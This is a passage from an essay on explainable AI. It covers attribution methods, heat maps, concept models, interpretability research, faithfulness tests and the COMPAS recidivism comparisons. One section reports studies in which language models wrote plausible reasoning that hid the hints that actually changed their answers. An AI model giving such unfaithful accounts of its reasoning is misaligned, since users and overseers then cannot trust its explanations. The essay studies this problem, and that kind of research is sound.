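None of these answers is a mistake. An applicant who wants to reduce her penalty quickly should look at the gradients or the counterfactual, both of which favour working on missed payments. If she wants to know what to blame for the penalty, the Shapley values reflect that it required both problems. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is 0, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

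For a linear model, the explanation methods mostly agree. The gradients are the model's coefficients. With the same baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the coefficient times the distance from the baseline, and so does LIME if it keeps all the features. A bank with a linear formula still has to choose a baseline, but with a network it also has to choose which question the explanation should answer, which gives it even more freedom to pick the main reason for a refusal.

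### Heat maps for images

Single pixels aren't reasons, but a region of an image might be. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, produce a heat map of the regions that raised the score for a particular answer, such as "cat". Their method works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid, called a feature map, that records where in the image its pattern occurs. Early layers respond to simple things like edges, and later ones to things like parts of objects. The layers at the very end discard the positions. Grad-CAM therefore uses the last layer that still has a grid:

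weight of map k = average, over all cells of map k, of the gradient of the "cat" score

heat map = max(0, sum over all maps of weight × map)

The first line measures how much the "cat" score would rise if a filter responded more strongly. The second adds up the feature maps in proportion to these measurements and removes the negative values, because they probably belong to something else in the picture, such as a dog. In effect, Grad-CAM replaces the last stage of the network with this weighted sum.

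Grad-CAM does not change the network, whereas an earlier method required engineers to rebuild and retrain it, which raised its error rate by about three percentage points. Grad-CAM can also produce different maps for "cat" and "dog" from the same photograph, which some sharper methods could hardly do. But its maps are coarse, with a grid of only 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used. A map could therefore locate a cat but not show which details led the network to classify it as a tiger cat. Combining Grad-CAM with a sharper method highlighted the cat's stripes.

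Even a perfect heat map shows only where the important evidence is. If the map highlights a mole, a doctor still doesn't know whether the network responded to the mole's colour, its outline or a ruler beside it.

### Explanations in terms of human concepts

"It has an irregular outline" would be a more useful explanation for that doctor. One way to get such explanations is TCAV, a method introduced in 2018. Researchers collect example images of a concept, such as stripes, and measure how sensitive the network's "zebra" score is to that concept. They can test only the concepts that somebody thinks of.

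A concept bottleneck model instead makes the network use concepts. The network first estimates whether each concept on a list is present, and a linear formula then turns those estimates into an answer. This formula can be as readable as the bank's loan formula.

Concept bottleneck models have two weaknesses. The listed concepts may not contain enough information for the task, which reduces accuracy. The network may also encode extra information in its concept estimates, a problem known as leakage. For example, a score of 0.83 rather than 0.81 for "yellow legs" might encode information about the species that is unrelated to its legs. According to earlier research cited in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026), leakage can be so severe that models with random words in place of concepts reach similar accuracy.

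De Santis and colleagues, at the Polytechnic University of Milan and MIT, take the concepts from a network that engineers have already trained for the task. MIT reported their method in March 2026. It has four steps:

1. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given image. Its training minimises (reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the numbers in the list), where a larger λ leaves fewer numbers active. Ideally, each number then stands for one concept.
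2. A language model that can process images, GPT-4.1, receives ten images that strongly activate one of the numbers and ten that don't, and proposes a name for what the first ten have in common.
3. GPT-4.1 marks the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images.
4. The researchers use those labels to train a layer that detects the concepts, and then fit a linear formula from the concepts to the answer.

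The third step is needed because a name is only a guess about what a number represents. To limit leakage, the researchers allow the model only five concepts per prediction. MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* reports that the model was more accurate than other concept models in tasks such as identifying bird species and skin lesions, but less accurate than black-box models.

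The result is a new model, though, not an explanation of how the original one reached its answers. A doctor can check how "clustered brown dots" contributed to a diagnosis of melanoma, but not how the model identified the dots, because a deep network still does that part.

### Features and circuits inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the calculation that the network itself performs. They use "feature" to mean a meaningful pattern of internal activity, rather than an input such as income, and "circuit" to mean a set of components and connections that together do a particular job.

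Early attempts to find internal features in single units, or neurons, were discouraging because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Sparse autoencoders became a popular way to separate the concepts again.

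To trace a circuit, researchers build a stand-in for the network from these separated features, run a prompt through it and draw a graph of which features affected which. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the strength of each link as the activity of the first feature times its weight on the second. The same multiplication gives each contribution in the loan formula. However, the weights are those of the stand-in rather than the original network, and the graph covers only one prompt.

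In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that neurons had been readable all along. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if strongly positive and strongly negative activity are counted separately, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the numbers depend on where he draws the line between one job and two. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give firmer evidence from a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the model's neurons, and a second AI used the descriptions to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would respond to a given passage or to random text.

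This qualifies the claim that nothing inside a network has a meaning of its own, but neurons still can't be read as coefficients, because a neuron's effect on an answer depends on the other neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Other researchers remain sceptical. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. The two percentages do not directly contradict each other, since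 someone could know what most neurons respond to and still be unable to follow how they produce an answer together.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example from Claude, the company's language model. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8 without mentioning a spider. To see how Claude reaches this answer, the researchers used gradients to find, for each word in its vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that makes Claude more likely to produce that word later, averaged over a thousand sample texts. The pattern for "spider" was active partway through Claude's processing of the prompt. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6.

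The replacement shows that Claude's answer depends on the "spider" pattern. If the pattern had only accompanied the calculation, replacing it would not have changed the answer.

The patterns found in this way hold a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers deleted them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it almost completely lost the ability to reason in several steps. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, adds that the readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the network's layers, and that the basic method finds only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the vocabulary. So the experiment identifies one intermediate step but doesn't explain how the network got from "spins webs" to "spider",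 or from "spider" to 8.

Fully explaining a large model is no longer the main aim of two leading interpretability teams. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many interpretability methods can find meaning where there is none, producing plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

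### What a language model writes about itself

A chatbot's explanation of its own answer is not guaranteed to match the calculation that produced the answer. If a user asks why it recommended one loan over another, it will usually give clear and sensible reasons. But the underlying language model produces those reasons the same way it produces all its text, by calculating which words are likely to come next, so they need explaining as much as the recommendation does.

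Such reasons can still be partly accurate, because the model can draw on some of its earlier internal activity when it writes them. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to choose a sport silently and then name it. Just before Claude answered, the pattern for "soccer" was active, and when the researchers replaced it with the one for "rugby", Claude named rugby. In this case, the report depended on the internal activity it was supposed to describe.

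Most of the network's activity is harder for Claude to report. In another experiment, the researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The part of the network that writes Spanish evidently doesn't use the pattern Claude uses to name the language it is reading, so Claude's answer didn't predict which language it would write in. People have a similar limitation. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's announcement of its circuit-tracing work, notes that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

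Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. This text is more plausibly part of the calculation, because the model uses it as input for the words that follow. It can still omit reasoning that the network does internally, and the share of reasoning done this way may be growing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

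A bank could also attach a chatbot to its loan network so that applicants can ask about refusals. The chatbot would have even less information about the decision, because it took no part in it and has no access to the network's internal activity. If the bank supplied Shapley values or a counterfactual, the chatbot could put them into plain English. Otherwise, it could only give general reasons why banks refuse similar applicants.

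## Computational tests: whether explanations match the model

If the bank prints Shapley values in its refusal letter, neither the applicant nor the loan officer can tell whether the values match what the network computed. Asking them would only measure how plausible the values seem. Researchers therefore run computational tests where they know something about the right answer. They can scramble the network and check that the explanation changes, delete the inputs the explanation ranks highest and check that the output changes, or plant a cause and check that the explanation includes it. They can also compare the explanations that several methods give for the same output.

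### Scrambling the network

If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should look different for a network that has not learned it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and made a new heat map at each stage. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They then compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

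Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant of gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM, the combination that had highlighted the tiger cat's stripes, failed for the same reason. A method that only traced outlines in the photograph would also have shown those stripes. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no trained network, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the heat maps.

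After the researchers randomized the top layers, integrated gradients produced a ranking of pixels that had almost no correlation with the original, provided the ranking took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. But the bird in the photograph was still visible in the map, because the method multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, which carries the picture into the map. An analyst who judged such maps by eye could easily accept one from a network trained on random labels.

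The first test has since become a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies it to a new image model and reports that the maps do change. Passing proves little, though, since a method that turned a network's weights into random speckle would also pass. Failing may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects and networks trained to label only one of them, so researchers knew which object a correct map should highlight. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed, as did plain gradients. In an ordinary photograph of a single object, a good explanation and a drawing of the object's edges may cover much the same pixels, which makes them hard to tell apart.

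### Deleting the inputs that matter

A deletion test blanks out the features that an explanation ranks highest. If the explanation is faithful, the model's performance should drop sharply, whereas blanking out the lowest-ranked features should do little harm. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, combine the two results in one score:

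score = (k ÷ 100) × (accuracy without the bottom k% of features − accuracy without the rest) ÷ original accuracy

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. Its accuracy falls to 85% without the bottom 80% of features, and to 55% without the top 20%. The score is 0.8 × (85 − 55) ÷ 90, or about 0.27. An explanation that ranked features at random would usually score much lower, because removing 80% of the features would then reduce accuracy more than removing 20%.

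Blanking out parts of a photograph makes it unlike the training data, as with the half-complete images used for Shapley values, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Oliva and Lago-Fernández found that blurring parts of an image reduced this problem. Researchers can also retrain the network without the deleted features, but they are then testing a different network.

Integrated gradients did best overall in the tests on tables, text and images, though results varied with the type of data and network. Methods with higher scores also agreed better with people's ratings of words and with the image regions people marked as relevant. This agreement is some evidence that the explanations are plausible, but weak evidence that they are faithful to the model, because a model can rely on things that no person would mark, as the program that sorted posts about religion by their message headers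 did.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a case where a deletion test and expert opinion disagreed. A language network chose scanning protocols for neuroradiology patients. Removing the words that a gradient-based explanation ranked highest made the network much less accurate, so the explanation passed the test. But experts found that the explanation often missed clinically decisive terms and favoured generic ones. Afroogh and colleagues at one point take this as a sign that the explanation misrepresented the network. Elsewhere they acknowledge that the network may have relied on the generic terms, in which case the explanation had exposed a bad model. The deletion test cannot show which is true, because the removed words may be only some of those that drove the output.

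Tests that use AI judges need similar care. In *XAI-ARENA*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate explanations from 1 to 7 on qualities such as clarity and faithfulness, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.69. The judge saw the explanation, the prediction and some background, but it could not inspect the calculation behind the prediction, so its faithfulness score measures how faithful an explanation appears.

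### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same output, and the results frequently conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. They cared most about whether two methods ranked the same features highest and whether those features counted for or against the output. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy contributed positively in one explanation and negatively in another.

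The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k features that two methods have in common. If LIME and SHAP share three of their top five features, their feature agreement is 0.6. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that both methods rank in the same position.

For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For images, LIME and SHAP ranked large regions in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90). But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of an image, ranked pixels in unrelated orders (a correlation of 0.001). On tabular data about defendants and borrowers, methods disagreed about as much when explaining a neural network as when explaining logistic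 regression, or more.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things, as they did for the bank's penalty unit. On the data about defendants, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

What practitioners do about disagreement is more worrying. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better. The second reason selects for plausibility, and could lead someone to discard the very explanation that had exposed a fault. Of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work,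 seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve it and two suggested measuring faithfulness. (The paper's often-quoted figure of 86% without a principled approach therefore represents 12 people.)

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

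### What an attribution cannot tell an applicant

Suppose two banks' networks both give a penalty of 0 to an applicant with a debt score of 0, and a penalty of 1 to an applicant with a debt score of 0.5. In the first network, the penalty rises steadily with debt. In the second, it climbs to 1.2 at a debt score of 0.4 and then falls steadily. If debt is the only feature and the baseline is 0, integrated gradients and Shapley values attribute a penalty of 1 to debt in both networks, because the attributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's penalty and the baseline penalty. But if the second applicant cut her debt score to 0.45, her penalty would fall to 0.9 at the first bank and rise to 1.1 at the second.

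Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any method that meets two conditions. The shares it assigns to features must add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output, and if the features do not interact, each must get the share it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

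The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. The methods give the right answer for linear models, which are too inflexible to meet the second assumption.

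Under these assumptions, every possible attribution is compatible with a model whose output rises when the feature increases slightly, and with another whose output falls. So for any rule that tries to read the direction from the attribution,

chance of recognising a rising model + chance of recognising a falling model ≤ 1

where each chance is for the model of that kind on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2, which is just as good. The same holds for the question of whether the output depends on the feature at all. An attribution of zero does not establish that the model ignores a feature, although researchers have drawn that conclusion about the eligibility rules for cancer trials.

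A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets. They moved individual features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions had predicted how the networks' outputs changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

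Integrated gradients did badly here but well in the deletion tests, which replace a feature with a blank value. That replacement is similar to the method's own comparison with a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues instead examined small changes to the real value. A bank could therefore cite a good deletion score for its explanations and still give applicants useless advice about what to change.

### Asking the model directly

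An auditor can get around this result simply by asking a precise question and running the model until the answer is clear. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, the auditor can try random values in that range and see whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this works if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, detecting such an effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms. By the same formula, one feature would need only five runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that may vary together, so the auditor needs a narrow question as well as access to the model.

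Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for a wider range of methods in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They count an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases more than the model's output for this case already does. The common methods fail this test when there is no limit on the model's complexity. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if we know only that the model is a smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative if we know only that it is a decision tree.

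A counterfactual can still be true. If the network approves an otherwise identical application with a debt score of 0.4, the applicant can count on approval at that score. But an arbitrarily complicated network might refuse her at 0.39. If there were a limit on how sharply the network's output could change with the debt score, she could also count on approval at scores close to 0.4. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that explanations include information about how stable the model is. They also cite earlier research showing that a company can make its explanations look innocent, and that outsiders have difficulty detecting this.

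*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features overlap, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If the bank holds two nearly identical records of missed payments, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first record, and the next run an equally accurate model that relies on the second. The ranking must then either change between runs or be wrong about one of the models. The bank can avoid this conflict by not ranking the two records against each other, much as it could report them as a group for its linear formula.

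### Hints planted in a language model's prompt

Researchers can test whether a language model explains its answers faithfully by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations revealed what had influenced their answers. In one version, the correct answer to every example in the prompt was option A. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The explanations from the two models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, almost never mentioned the influence and gave reasonable-sounding arguments for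 the wrong option.

Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. This was better than in 2023, but someone reading the reasoning would still have missed the real cause of the answer in most cases.

Developers have since replaced all of these models. Work in 2026 has extended the tests to many more open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier tests covered almost only companies' closed models or a single open family, usually DeepSeek's. It also cites findings that unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer, and that training a model for consistency can narrow the gap between its stated and actual reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) concerns a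 separate gap, between the reasoning a model writes and the answer it then gives. A user who sees only the answer could miss a hint that the model acknowledged in its reasoning.

Percentages from different studies are hard to compare because a person, or more often another model, has to decide whether a text discloses that the model used the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* is a March 2026 paper on this problem. Hint tests also catch only one type of omission, on questions that a model can often answer without written steps. When a model can't do a long calculation internally, the written steps are more likely to be part of how it gets the answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative even if it is "unfaithful" in these tests.

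### Would a faithful explanation replace the model?

The best-known objection to post-hoc explanations, which does not depend on any of these tests, is that they "must be wrong" (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that an explanation matching everything the model computes would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. Any explanation used alongside the model must therefore be inaccurate somewhere. She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, which she believes are seldom less accurate than black-box models.

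This argument is convincing against a readable copy of the whole model. If the bank had a short formula that gave every applicant the same score as the network for the same reasons, it could switch the network off. But people often need much less than a copy, and an explanation can leave out most of a model without being wrong about the part it covers. Suppose a regulator asks only whether an applicant's postcode can affect her score, and engineers prove that it can't. That answer is completely faithful, though nobody could score a loan application with it. A counterfactual that the bank has checked by running the model is also faithful without being a substitute for the model.

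Rudin's examples show that explanations often go beyond what anyone has checked. An explanatory model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, who has no way of knowing. Even a model that agrees perfectly may give the wrong reasons. Her main example is COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. According to Rudin, the formula may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A simple model could then predict the scores quite accurately and still give a defendant a false reason. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions".

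Rudin also gives an example of how little a heat map explains, even if it is accurate. For one photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map of the evidence for "transverse flute".

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an approximation can be valuable even if it is literally false, just as scientists learn from idealised models. If an explanation helps a doctor predict how a system's output would change with a patient's data, she understands something about the system. Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations are only one of several remedies and may fail to reveal when a model relies on an accidental pattern.

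The comparison with science is only partly fair, because a physicist who ignores air resistance usually knows roughly how much error this causes, whereas a bank that sends out Shapley values generally doesn't know when they will mislead. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) therefore argues that approximate explanations can contribute to scientific knowledge if researchers acknowledge the approximation and test the hypotheses that the explanations suggest. A biologist can test a hypothesis from a heat map in the laboratory, and if the experiment succeeds, it hardly matters whether the map was faithful to the model. This defence is much weaker for a refused applicant, who has no such experiment to run.

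### The case for moving beyond explainable AI

Afroogh and nearly 50 colleagues from universities and companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM, want researchers to stop trying to win users' trust with post-hoc explanations. They list 13 problems, including heat maps that do not depend on the model, methods that give contradictory explanations, and a trade-off between making explanations accurate and making them easy to follow. They do not object to interpretable models, or to developers using the same tools to find bugs.

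They also turn Rudin's argument into a formal paradox. Suppose a second model explains a black box. If the second model matches the black box completely, the black box was already interpretable and needed no explaining. If it doesn't, a third model has to explain how the first two are related, a fourth has to explain the third, and so on forever.

The second half of this argument is weak. An engineer can measure how far an explanation departs from a model by running both on the same cases and counting the differences, without a third model. Under the paradox, every incomplete explanation also counts as a failure, although Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed grading faithfulness by degree. The practical problems on the list are better reasons for doubt than the paradox.

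Afroogh and colleagues propose having qualified experts test and certify AI systems, rather than giving users explanations. They compare this to paracetamol, which people took safely for decades while scientists only partly understood how it works. They also call for better scientific foundations, systems that suit particular groups of users, and continued research into how models work internally, without claims that this research explains the world.

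Certification would help a patient who wants to know whether a diagnostic system is generally reliable, but it would do less for a woman whose bank refused her a loan. A network can pass every test of average performance and still have scored her on somebody else's missed payment. She can correct that error only if the bank tells her what it counted against her.

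## Accuracy comparisons: what an interpretable model costs

People in the surveys and citizens' juries had to choose between explanation and accuracy, but that choice is unnecessary when a readable model predicts as well as a black box. Whether one does depends mostly on the kind of data. Readable models often match black boxes, or come close, on tables of facts about people, but they don't match them on images, speech or open-ended language.

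### Rudin's claim about structured data

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her strongest claim concerns structured data with meaningful features, which means tables whose columns record things like income or past arrests. On such data, she argues, logistic regression and short lists of rules often do about as well as deep networks, random forests and boosted trees, provided that someone has prepared the data properly. (A boosted tree model adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before. A person can read any one of the trees but not the total.)

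Two of Rudin's examples come from her own work. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of data. Her team gained much more by reading the models, finding false assumptions and faults in the data, and refitting them. In 2018, FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicts credit defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model, which needed no separate explanation, and won one of the prizes. She reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

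The statistician David Hand had reached a milder conclusion in the 2000s. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), he showed that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The lost predictive power might not matter to a shop that forecasts sales, but it could matter a great deal in cancer screening.

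### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin expects accurate readable models to exist because several models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well. Suppose the bank tests its models on 1,000 past loans, and the best one is right 80% of the time. That figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a model that scored 79% may be just as good. It may also work differently, relying on debt where the first relies on income. Rudin calls the models that come close to the best accuracy the "Rashomon set." She argues that a large and varied set probably contains at least one model that people can read.

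The last step is a conjecture, since a large set of models could contain only complicated ones. The first step is easier to confirm. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* describes 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions, all fitted to the same records of Florida defendants using the same six yes-or-no features.

Having many good models also creates a problem. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that equally accurate additive models can give different or even contradictory accounts of the same data. Models that used only a few features had the fewest curves to read, but they could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) treats the variety as a chance to give each user the model that suits them best. The refused applicant might object that another equally accurate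 model might have approved her. She can see from the bank's formula exactly why this model refused her, but the formula doesn't show why the bank chose it over the others.

### COMPAS: a secret score against two features

The best-known comparison concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score that ProPublica accused of depending on race. Its owner, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the score is based on 137 questions put to defendants after arrest, such as whether their parents have ever been in prison. COMPAS then rates the risk of any new offence, and of a violent one, from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

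COMPAS is a black box mainly because it is secret. Experts designed it without machine learning, and the company's documentation describes a weighted sum, which Rudin thinks people could read if the company published it. Outsiders can't check the documentation, though Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, using records from Broward County, Florida. They looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history or other risk factors. If age entered the formula as the documentation describes, those scores would lie on a straight line, but they lay on a curve. Rudin and colleagues accept that a company needs some protection to spend years developing such a score, but they reply that academics have always been willing to do this kind of work at no cost to the courts.

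In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested whether COMPAS was more accurate than a much simpler method. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a Broward County defendant would reoffend within two years.

| Method | Information used | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | Answers from a 137-item questionnaire | 65.4% |
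| Logistic regression | Seven facts, including age, sex and criminal record | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression | Age and number of previous convictions | Almost the same as COMPAS |
| People recruited online | A short description with the same seven facts | 62% |
| Always predicting "no" | None | 52% |

Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019) reports the models' figures and notes that the gap between 65.4% and 66.6% is not statistically significant. The figure for people, an average across 400 participants, comes from *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. The last row follows from the records, in which 48% of the 7,214 defendants reoffended.

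Rudin's group had a program called CORELS search for the best short list of rules. It minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. On the Broward County data, the search took less than a minute. The resulting list, which a judge could memorise, predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that it catches about as many reoffenders as COMPAS and raises about as many false alarms.

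The company, equivant, disputes the comparison. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* states that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items record a defendant's needs. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who have no ties to the company, agree in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that relatively few items affect the score. They add that information about needs helps probation officers plan treatment or training, which a formula with two features can't do.

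The two sides partly count different things. In the documentation that Rudin and colleagues used, the final step for violent offences combines five numbers (two ages and three subscales), but the subscales draw on 26 answers. The count matters because staff make typing errors. Rudin calculates that if 1% of entries are wrong, more than half of 130-item questionnaires contain a mistake. At that error rate, about a quarter of scores based on 28 inputs would rest on at least one wrong entry, compared with about 2% of scores based on two inputs.

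equivant also suspects that Dressel and Farid tested the two-feature formula on the same data they had fitted it to, which would inflate its accuracy. A formula with three adjustable numbers and thousands of cases has little room for that, although results from one Florida county may not hold elsewhere. Holsinger and colleagues point out that COMPAS did beat the online participants by a significant margin, even though those participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. That weakens the claim that COMPAS is no better than untrained people, but it leaves the comparison with the simple formulas untouched.

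The COMPAS case is weaker evidence about machine learning, because COMPAS isn't a machine learning model. But Rudin cites other research in which standard machine learning methods were about as accurate as readable models at predicting reoffending. The same limit on accuracy may apply to all of them. Even the best formula in the table is only about 15 points more accurate than always predicting "no", perhaps because reoffending depends on events that nobody could have recorded in advance.

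A readable formula does not make the errors fairer either. *Algorithmic fairness* describes ProPublica's finding that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label from COMPAS. The two-feature formula is about as biased as COMPAS, and Rudin and colleagues found that a model based on age alone is just as unfair by ProPublica's measure. But a defence lawyer can see where the imbalance comes from in the readable formula and argue about whether age should count.

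### Accuracy and understanding measured together

People may not understand a model even if researchers call it interpretable. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) measured both accuracy and understanding on two public-policy problems. The first was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that schools could tutor them. The second was to predict which of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. The researchers assumed that the authorities could act on only a quarter of cases, so they also measured how often a model was right about the cases it flagged among the quarter it ranked highest.

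| Problem | Model | Correct overall | Correct in the top quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | Boosted trees | 89% | 77% |
| Students | Logistic regression | 88% | 77% |
| Houses | Boosted trees | 89% | 85% |
| Houses | Logistic regression | 88% | 75% |
| Houses | Decision tree | 86% | 78% |

The best readable model was about one point behind in overall accuracy on both problems. In the top quarter, it matched the boosted trees for students but was seven points behind for houses. That gap would mean up to 380 more wasted visits if assessors visited a quarter of the houses. The researchers had presumably already given up some accuracy by removing zip codes from the housing data. Zip codes were the most important features in their first models but also correlate strongly with race.

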